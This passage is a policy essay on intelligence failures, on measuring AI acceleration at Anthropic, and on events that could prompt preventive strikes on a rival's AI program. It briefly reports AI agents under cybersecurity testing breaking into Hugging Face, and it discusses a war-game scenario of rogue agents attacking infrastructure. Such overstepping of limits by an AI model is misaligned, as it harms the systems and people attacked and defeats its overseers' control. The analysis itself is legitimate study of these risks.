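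All these experiments used pictures and lasted seconds or minutes, whereas analysts work from written files and have months to consult them. Heuer expected psychologists to complain that he had oversimplified. The experiments make his account of intelligence work plausible, but the main evidence for it has to come from real cases.

### False alarms and shifting baselines

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studied surprise attacks, put more of the blame on leaders. In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, he argued that the leaders who read intelligence make the worst mistakes more often than the people who collect or analyze it.

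False alarms give leaders a reason to stop listening. Egypt held exercises and called up reservists many times in 1973, and that spring Israel went on a costly alert for a war that did not come. By October, another Egyptian exercise looked routine. A gradual danger causes a similar problem even when the warnings are sound, because almost every warning comes before anything has happened. An official who has heard for ten years that a rival is getting close will probably discount the next warning, even though the rival is closer than ever.

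As in the rotating scene, the standard of comparison also shifts, because an annual assessment usually starts from the previous year's and reports what has changed since then. A force that grows 20% a year never seems to change remarkably, but after five years it is about two and a half times as large.

Leaders may also have based a policy on the old judgment. Reconsidering that judgment would mean admitting that the policy might be wrong, and no single small change seems important enough to justify doing so.

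### Iran, 1978–79

At a dinner in Tehran on the last night of 1977, President Carter called Iran under the Shah "an island of stability". Nine days later, police fired on religious protesters in the city of Qom. Mourners gathered forty days after the deaths, as custom required, and new clashes led to more deaths and more mourning. The crowds grew through the summer. On September 8, troops fired on demonstrators in Tehran, and in the autumn strikes spread to the oil fields. The Shah left the country on January 16, 1979.

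A CIA paper in August 1978 concluded that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'pre-revolutionary' situation". In late September, the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, did not seriously raise the possibility of the Shah's fall until November 9, in a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable".

Jervis examined this failure for the CIA soon afterward and later published his findings in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Analysts believed that the Shah was strong and would use full force if the protests seriously threatened him. Month after month, they took his restraint, which came from indecision or weakness, as evidence that the protests were not a serious threat. By the time events could disprove this belief, it was too late for a warning to be of much use.

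The analysts were also few in number and short of information. American officials had avoided contact with the opposition, and Washington did not know that the Shah had cancer. Jervis claims only that the analysts should have been less confident, not that better ones would have predicted the revolution. CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that critics who already know how events turned out tend to exaggerate how well they would have done.

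### German rearmament

Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in the 1930s. The Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and forbidden it an air force. British intelligence knew of secret violations before Hitler announced an air force and conscription in March 1935. German military spending rose from about 1% of national income in 1933 to nearly 20% in 1938. The historian Wesley Wark shows in *The Ultimate Enemy* (1985) that British analysts underestimated the threat at first and overestimated it from about 1936.

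Neither Britain nor France used force to stop German rearmament. In June 1935 Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35% as large as its own. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, France would not act without British support, and Britain did not want to fight. Many people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had been unfair to Germany, and both governments feared air raids. The political scientists Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argued in 2008 that British leaders understood the danger fairly well and chose to buy time because they expected British rearmament to improve their position.

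If Ripsman and Levy are right, better intelligence would have changed little in this case. Hitler's announcement and the march into the Rhineland were also conspicuous, and neither led to a preventive war. Inaction against a growing rival therefore does not show that analysts missed the growth, since leaders may have seen it and decided that fighting would be worse.

### What outsiders could see at Anthropic

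Progress in AI ought to be easier to notice than unrest in Iran, because METR's chart of time horizons shows seven years of models on one page. A change in the speed of progress is much harder to notice. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, models after nine months would have about 2.3 times the time horizon that the old trend predicts. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.3 times the lower end of its confidence interval. With a single measurement that imprecise, an analyst would need about nine months to rule out the old trend. Several measurements together would reveal the change sooner, but only to someone who was looking for it.

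The public chart also omits the strongest models. Anthropic's unreleased models make it untenable to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that the pace of improvement had doubled, but it considered this very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

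The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

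Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR let Anthropic remove nonpublic information but kept the right to disclose any removals and whether important findings depended on what was removed. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

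Anthropic's wish not to help other developers is reasonable, but it creates a lasting problem for rival governments, because the details that would best show how fast a company is progressing may also help others catch up. A government then has to trust METR's judgment or rely on ambiguous public evidence, and ambiguous evidence is the easiest to fit to existing beliefs.

An earlier disagreement shows how much wording matters. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording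 could easily have reassured readers.

The acceleration surprised many people who follow AI closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some of the evidence was already public, however. Six weeks earlier, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one for a Haiku model had put it at about 1.7. Many readers changed their forecasts only when METR published its assessment. This fits Heuer's account, but METR also had new evidence, so some readers were learning something they could not have known before.

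Measurement is also getting harder. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues says so, and Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks in its index. METR can add harder tasks, but many call for judgment and have no answer that a computer can check. In one such task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. Such results are useful but hard to compare with seven years of coding scores. An analyst who sees the old measure flatten and the new one start low could wrongly conclude that progress has slowed.

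### Remedies and the evidence for them

Heuer recommends that analysts state their assumptions, set out alternative views, and periodically re-examine important questions from the beginning. He also observes that people new to a subject sometimes notice what specialists with ten years' experience have missed. METR carried out a re-examination of this kind at Anthropic and reached a conclusion its own staff had not expected.

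Fresh teams can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military power from the agency's own files. The group's members, who came with strong views of their own, thought the agency had been too complacent. Their forecast for one Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was about twice the actual number. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in October 2023.

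A government or company can also choose its indicators in advance by writing down what it would expect to see if its view were wrong. In 1978, analysts who believed the Shah was strong might have set a date by which he should have restored order. Analysts tracking AI should compare recent progress with a fixed earlier period. If a developer's pace doubles steadily over a year, it grows only about 6% a month, so a report that compares each month with the previous one will never show a striking change. METR avoided this problem by comparing recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

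Anthropic's experience suggests that such indicators help but leave room for argument. METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. It also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. The threshold gave METR something definite to dispute, but it did not settle when the company had crossed it.

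Heuer promoted a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts trained in the technique with others who used no particular method. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' estimates and correcting them statistically to make the probabilities consistent improved accuracy substantially. The exercise was short and supplied all the evidence at once, so it did not test whether either method helps when evidence arrives over months.

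## Events that could trigger action while capability grows smoothly

An event often persuades busy leaders to act on a gradual danger better than an analyst's report does. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give examples from three presidencies. George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad until the attacks of September 11, 2001. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolts began. Joe Biden wanted predictable relations with Moscow until Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could foresee many of the trends behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes.

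### How events move governments

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews in Washington between 1976 and 1979 to find out why some subjects suddenly get the government's attention. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three largely separate streams: problems, which gain and lose attention; proposals, which specialists develop for years whether or not anyone has asked for them; and politics, which changes with elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to attach their proposal to a problem that leaders care about. The window usually closes soon, so people with a proposal ready have a large advantage.

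The Iraq war of 2003 shows that a window of this kind can lead to preventive war, even against a country that had little to do with the event that opened it. Iraq did not carry out the September 11 attacks, and the attacks revealed nothing new about its weapons. But Congress had made the removal of Saddam Hussein official American policy in 1998, and several people who had publicly urged it that year held senior posts by 2001. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, argued for attacking Iraq at a meeting at Camp David the weekend after the attacks. The United States invaded eighteen months later.

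Kingdon thought a single event usually doesn't move a subject up the agenda by itself. An event has more effect if it confirms an existing worry, if later investigation shows the problem is widespread, or if similar events follow.

Thomas Birkland studied such events more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997), using congressional hearings and news coverage after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of it at about the same time.

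Birkland found that attention often rose after a disaster, but what followed depended on who was organized to use that attention. A community of scientists and engineers wanted to reduce the damage from future earthquakes. Hurricanes had few such advocates, so Congress talked mostly about relief for victims. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and passed a law seventeen months later. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, supporters and opponents of nuclear power each saw the accident as support for their existing views.

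Some of the most important evidence about a rival's AI would not meet this definition. If spies learned that a foreign laboratory had automated its research, officials could debate the discovery without the public knowing, as Israeli officials did after obtaining photographs of the Syrian reactor. AI incidents will also stand out less if they become common.

Governments can also act on a mistaken idea of what happened. When a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. Within weeks, a White House commission recommended tighter airport security. Congress also provided money for machines to detect explosives. Investigators eventually attributed the explosion to fuel vapor in a tank.

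### Sputnik

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a missile that could reach any part of the world. Such missiles would put American cities in danger, but the announcement drew little public reaction. On October 4, a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, an 84-kilogram metal sphere that did little except transmit a radio signal. Amateur radio operators around the world picked up the signal, and people went outside to watch part of the rocket cross the evening sky.

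Sputnik surprised the American public much more than it surprised the government. In March 1957, intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite before the end of the year. The United States might have launched one first. An Army rocket flew high and fast enough in September 1956 that, with a working final stage, it could probably have put a small payload into orbit. President Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

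Few people shared his calm. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November, and over the next year the federal government created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA and began spending heavily on science education. Many politicians also became convinced that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful of long-range launchers.

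The Sputnik launch was evidence that the Soviet Union could build large rockets, but the reaction was out of proportion to what it added to the evidence from the Soviet missile test in August. It alarmed Americans about a hostile rival's military strength but did not lead to an attack. A policy paper that Eisenhower approved in January 1955 had rejected preventive war, and Soviet bombers could already have retaliated. The alarm instead helped proposals for rockets, laboratories and schools.

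### What recent AI events changed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" that month. A week after the release, DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

R1 performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had first shown the previous September, so it did not mark a jump in capability. DeepSeek had already released the underlying model, V3, in December. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the existing trend in efficiency. R1's release instead made investors and politicians aware of how close Chinese developers were to American ones.

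President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Several governments banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, and members of Congress proposed restrictions on Chinese AI. In April the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, but in July it said it would grant the licenses. DeepSeek's success therefore added to the pressure for export controls, but commercial and diplomatic interests soon pulled the other way. (American controls on AI chips had begun in 2022, so R1 was not their original cause.)

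In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR's investigation in August found that hundreds of agents had joined in. The incident came close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could happen. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the agents belonged to an American company, so people who wanted action turned to that company and its regulators. California sued OpenAI in November.

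Public alarm rose sharply in September after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. No particular leap in capability triggered the alarm. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law and would mainly restrict developers in the United States.

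Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, but less than three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead the force, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). It will consult mostly domestic groups, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists as consumers, public interest and religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure, and AI companies.

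The main new U.S. step toward China that autumn was an agreement to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, American officials had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the agreement to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. It has no enforcement or verification and does not change who is ahead. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel.

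The September alarm was not the only reason for the talks, and perhaps not an important one. Asia Times (2026) points out that Reuters had reported plans for an AI dialogue on July 21. Chinese commentators said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

American pressure on China's AI continued independently of the break-in. Months before it, for instance, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The closest thing to a proposal for harsher action came in August, when the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged the government to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development. That is well short of recommending an intervention, but in Kingdon's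 terms it is how a proposal is made ready for a policy window.

None of these events seems to have led a government to sabotage or attack a foreign AI program, although successful covert sabotage might not be public. This is fairly weak evidence about the future, because even if each event had a one in five chance of leading to an attack, there would be no attack after any of the three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

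The chance of an attack may also grow while the events stay much the same. Suppose that four striking AI events happen each year, and that the probability of each leading to an attack starts at 0.1% and doubles annually as leaders become more worried. The chance of at least one attack in five years is then about 12%, with roughly half of that risk in the fifth year. An official who concluded from the first two years that such events are harmless would badly underestimate the risk by the fifth.

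### Five kinds of trigger

Events could lead to preventive action through different mechanisms, depending on what a hesitant government is missing.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress reaches a military tipping point | AI lets one side locate missile submarines | The likely result of a war |
| A declaration | A company claims to have built AGI | Beliefs about how far a rival has come |
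| A political act | A government starts a crash program | Beliefs about what a rival intends |
| An accident or attack | AI agents shut down power stations | Public support for doing something |
| A crisis with another cause | A war over Taiwan | The extra cost of attacking AI sites |

An event is a more plausible trigger if it would happen at a recognizable time and provide what the government had lacked in order to act. Knowing how states behaved after similar events also helps in judging its plausibility.

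### Finding the submarines

Missile submarines protect a nuclear power because an enemy cannot find them all. If AI made them easier to find, for example by picking out faint patterns in data from many sensors, a small improvement in detection could greatly raise the odds of a successful first strike.

Suppose a country has *n* submarines at sea, each with the same independent chance *m* of escaping an attacker's search. If the attacker can sink any submarine it finds, it destroys them all with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The following results are for ten submarines, as steady progress keeps halving *m*.

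| Chance that a given submarine escapes | Chance of destroying all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 12.5% | 26% |
| 6.3% | 52% |
| 3.1% | 73% |
| 1.6% | 85% |

The first three halvings raise the attacker's odds from almost zero to better than even. Fearon's proof about small concessions has to exclude this kind of sharp change. Yet the odds still rise continuously, and no point in the table is an obvious place to say the balance has tipped.

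An attacker would also want much better than even odds, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, it would have to reduce each submarine's chance of escape to 0.1%, which takes about nine halvings. The attacker's odds therefore rise fastest well before a cautious government could rely on them. If the submarines' chances are not independent, as when a single new sensor finds either all of them or none, the odds could jump. But a single countermeasure could then hide all of them again.

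AI may help the submarines too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND analysis, advises the American military to use AI to exploit deception, among other things. For instance, a navy could use cheap drones that sound like submarines. Delaney likewise doubts that even superintelligence could easily disarm a nuclear power, which also has missiles on land and can keep its launch systems off any network.

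The biggest problem with this trigger is that the threatened side may not know about it. A navy that can track its rival's submarines has good reason to keep that secret. During the Cold War, American seabed listening devices tracked noisy Soviet submarines for years. Soviet leaders learned how vulnerable the submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval officer who sold them secrets from the late 1960s until 1985. They responded by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them in defended waters close to home. So even a state that discovered its deterrent was in danger had less drastic options than war, although AI might leave less time to use them.

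The side that gains the ability has its own motive to act, since it may expect to lose the advantage. This resembles Barak's argument about Iran's zone of immunity, and the decision would likewise depend on a private estimate by the attacker's experts.

### Declarations and national programs

If a leading company declared that it had built AGI, the announcement would at least have a definite date. The news would reach every government within minutes, and allies could discuss it without sharing secret intelligence.

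Without an agreed test for AGI, it is hard to know whether to believe a company that claims to have built it. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an expert panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, because a lot of money depended on such a declaration. A foreign government would have even more reason to want a check but would be less likely to get one. CNAS recommends that the United States develop its own way to track the performance of leading systems, which would make officials less dependent on company announcements.

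Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and no government has publicly treated this as a reason to act against the company. This is partial evidence that an announcement alone doesn't provoke action, and a bare claim to AGI probably wouldn't either. The claim would be more likely to provoke action if a striking demonstration came with it, or if officials had already named AGI as their red line and would look weak if they ignored the claim.

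A national crash program is stronger evidence of a government's intentions, since it commits public money and usually a deadline. But "program" is a broad term. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a Washington group that works on technology competition with China, counted at least two Chinese national programs that openly aimed at AGI: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which does basic research and trains talent, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. If programs like these count, China had met the condition for action before January 2025, and the United States did not attack.

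The United States started a large program of its own that November, the Genesis Mission, which is to use AI to speed up scientific discovery. The order creating it compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that the order also describes the United States as in a decisive race. China did not publicly treat the order as a reason for preventive action, perhaps because the mission is about science rather than superintelligence.

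Political acts can also come in small steps. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the mission after AI measures taken that January, April, July and September, including a plan with nearly a hundred actions. A rival trying to identify when American policy became a bid for dominance could have picked any of several dates.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative is a harder test. In a televised speech in March 1983, he announced a program to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied that it was an attempt to disarm his country. The program was public, had a clear starting date, and might have given the United States a decisive strategic advantage if it had worked. The Soviet Union protested, sought limits in arms talks and studied ways to defeat the system. Its scientists came to think they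 could defeat it for far less than it would cost, and any attack would have meant nuclear war.

A crash program to build superintelligence might frighten a rival more if the rival saw no cheap countermeasure. Still, rivals have usually responded to big programs by starting their own, so announcing a crash program would probably speed up the race before it led to an attack.

### Accidents and attacks

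An accident can anger the public, which declarations and budgets rarely do. When the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor in February 1898, about 260 sailors died. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976, a navy study concluded that the likely cause was a fire in the ship's own coal bunker. The United States and Spain had been quarreling over Cuba for years, and the explosion increased support for a war that some politicians already wanted.

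An accident abroad can also lead to cooperation. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe while Soviet officials said nothing for two days. No government threatened to shut down Soviet reactors by force. By September, states had negotiated a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. The incident channel that the United States and China have agreed to is similar, with the advantage that they set it up before a disaster between them.

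Americans thought the *Maine* was a deliberate attack, whereas Chernobyl was plainly an accident that hurt the Soviet Union most. An AI incident could be much harder to interpret. If agents running on Chinese servers shut down an American power grid, the cause might be an order from Beijing, criminals using a stolen model, or agents that nobody controlled. Each explanation would call for a different response, and investigators might need weeks to determine which was correct.

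One of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which players had to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. An attack by uncontrolled agents does not point to an enemy to retaliate against, but it could strengthen the argument that a rival's program is too dangerous to leave running.

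An accident is therefore one of the more plausible triggers, if it is severe and seems to come from the rival's program. The Hugging Face break-in met neither condition from an American point of view.

### A crisis over something else

Most strikes on nuclear programs took place during wars already under way, so this history best supports a trigger unrelated to the technology.

A war over Taiwan is the most obvious event that could trigger a strike on a rival's AI data centers. In peacetime, a government that bombed them would risk starting a war. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, much of the harm from a war would happen with or without the strike. Suppose that destroying the data centers is worth 10 to the attacker. In peacetime, the strike has a 30% chance of starting a war that would mean a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 30. During a war, the strike might only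 raise the chance of nuclear escalation by one percentage point. If escalation would mean a loss of 500, the expected loss is 5. The strike would then be worthwhile, even though neither side's AI had improved.

AI may be involved in such a war from the beginning. Defense One (2026) describes a war game held for American lawmakers in July, which simulated a conflict over Taiwan with AI-enabled cyberattacks. Officials have long worried that China could delay American forces by sabotaging the ports, railways and airports that move them. Representative Michael McCaul said lawmakers had received extensive briefings on what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in the wrong hands, and estimated that China was three to five months behind. During a summer war, a government that believed its enemy would have such a model by autumn might well want to destroy the computers that would run it.

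Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would slow AI development in the United States even if China took no action against American data centers, so a crisis over the island could have a preventive effect without anyone planning it.

Attacks on AI sites during a war over Taiwan could be preventive, because their purpose would be to limit what the enemy could do later. The main objection is that the war itself would not start as a preventive war about AI. That is true, but fear of a rival's growing AI power might make leaders less willing to compromise over Taiwan in the first place.

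### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

In Two Moonshots, one of a series of exercises about the arrival of AGI, RAND also tested how people respond to a declaration and a national program together. Girven, writing for RAND, says that by late 2025 its researchers had run 52 sessions across the series, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, technologists, researchers and industry leaders as players. The players had spent more than 1,400 hours in these two-hour sessions, which implies about thirteen people per session.

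*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, in which players acted as senior American officials and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the first turn, the players saw intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support. After each turn, the players discussed what the news meant for national security and what to recommend to the president.

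These two triggers were about as clear as triggers get, with a sum of money, a deadline and a claim of success. But players still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly what AI developers at home and abroad had achieved, and whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage.

Many of their recommendations were about helping American developers, often through more investment and looser energy regulation, and in some cases by giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

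Players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The more a player valued reaching AGI first, the more seriously they considered measures that could destabilize relations with China. As with Three Mile Island and nuclear power, the event made the decision urgent but did not settle the underlying disagreement.

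Six short sessions are not much evidence about a real crisis. The players risked nothing and had come to discuss AGI, so the exercise could not show whether busy officials would have paid attention to the same reports. It also gave the players the news in two large pieces, whereas a real program might grow through a series of budget increases, and a real company might claim a little more with each model.

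The exercise suggests how a clear event could make preventive action more likely. Players who expected a first-mover advantage from AGI wanted an aggressive response, and Predd and colleagues observe that this would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures give skeptics a chance to object, but with a rival's deadline only twelve months away, officials who already favored action would have a strong argument for skipping the procedures.

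## The argument that gradual progress defuses conflict

Mazarr doubts that any country will suddenly gain the kind of lasting advantage that some players in Two Moonshots expected from AGI. He thinks there will be no right moment for a preventive attack, not even one that is hard to see, because no single advance in AI will be worth a war.

### Many small advances

Mazarr makes this argument in reply to MAIM, whose proponents fear that one country will leap to superintelligence and dominate the others. He calls this "a world that's not likely to exist" and expects superintelligence to come from about a thousand small steps, probably over a longer period than some of its advocates predict.

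He also expects progress to be uneven. AI may become far better than people at some kinds of work long before others. He expects extra intelligence to help less in biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions because they involve so much complexity and chance. Developers will probably also need new ways to train models and connect computing hardware, and as they try different approaches, their strengths will differ even more.

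Using a breakthrough also takes time, because scientists have to check the discovery and factories have to make whatever it leads to. Mazarr thinks many of AI's advantages will take years to produce tangible results, and a rival could use those years to respond.

Uneven progress can make the balance of power change smoothly even if AI itself improves in jumps. Suppose a country's strength depends equally on ten fields, and AI causes a sudden leap in each. If the leaps come at different times over five years, none changes the total by more than a tenth. But if a single cause, such as automated research, sets off all ten together, the total jumps too. Mazarr's argument therefore works best if the fields advance fairly independently.

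Mazarr expects the transition to bring a long series of incidents in which somebody designs a deadly pathogen, hackers attack essential services, or an AI system does unintended harm. Some of these could be very serious, but few would come from another great power, and attacking a rival's data centers would not prevent them.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he thinks promises would be a starting point.

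The strategy also calls for much better intelligence about foreign AI, which Mazarr expects to become more important than reports on foreign armies. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell far enough behind to consider desperate measures.

The most important part is resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-related disasters, for example by protecting power grids and planning how to operate with damaged systems. Mazarr compares this to the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which he thinks lasted because neither side could get away with a first strike. He thinks MAIM reverses that logic by making the threat of a first strike permanent.

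Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Part of the plan is to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

The parts of Mazarr's strategy can work against each other. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a country cannot both protect its AI as fully as possible and reassure rivals by leaving it vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, advise against hardening AI sites in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

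A country that invests to keep up can look like it is trying to win. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look like a threat to the other. More spying could also produce false alarms. AI Frontiers warns that a state could mistake a rival's normal work for a dangerous advance.

Some measures avoid these problems. Mueller observes that many kinds of resilience threaten nobody, and that being able to identify who carried out a covert attack is useful under almost any strategy. These measures would be worth having even if Mazarr is wrong about the pace of AI.

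### How much a lead would be worth

Fearon, whose models explain preventive war, argues in the same volume that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. His argument does not depend on gradual progress, because he expects a nuclear power to remain very hard to conquer even if a rival makes a sudden breakthrough.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but is quite safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. The United States already has far more soldiers, money and warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea disarm. He therefore doubts that even enormous economic growth from AGI would make much difference.

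He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter a lot. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win if it cares more about what is in dispute.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a nearly perfect defense or a strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons. A perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle small bombs into the country, much as criminals smuggle drugs. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time.

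Fearon thinks nobody could know how likely such a strike would be to succeed. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse them against the real target. A national air traffic system is also very complicated, but people run it every day and can learn from its failures. AGI could simulate the strike, but the simulation would rest on assumptions that nobody had been able to check.

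If a strike requires 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.99% of the time, the whole strike succeeds about 90% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds only 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that a step fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts, the attacker would need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. Backup weapons would make some steps less critical, but an overlooked flaw could affect the backups too.

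Fearon allows for some exceptions. An AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders and generals would defeat these safeguards, though he considers that fanciful. He takes more seriously the possibility that better targeting could help a state seize disputed territory, for instance if China attacked Taiwan. An AI that could disable an enemy's military communications and block every cyberattack in return might also give its owner a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a time.

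Weisiger (2025) finds in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the advantages of having AGI first would be smaller than many people expect. He separates the benefits of better decisions from the benefits of faster decisions.

Better decisions help less in war than in many other activities because the enemy can be unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to choose between two routes, even a perfect intelligence will guess the route correctly only half the time. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant but risky, since quicker French and British generals might have cut off the attacking army. AGI could identify the best plan available, but that plan could still fail.

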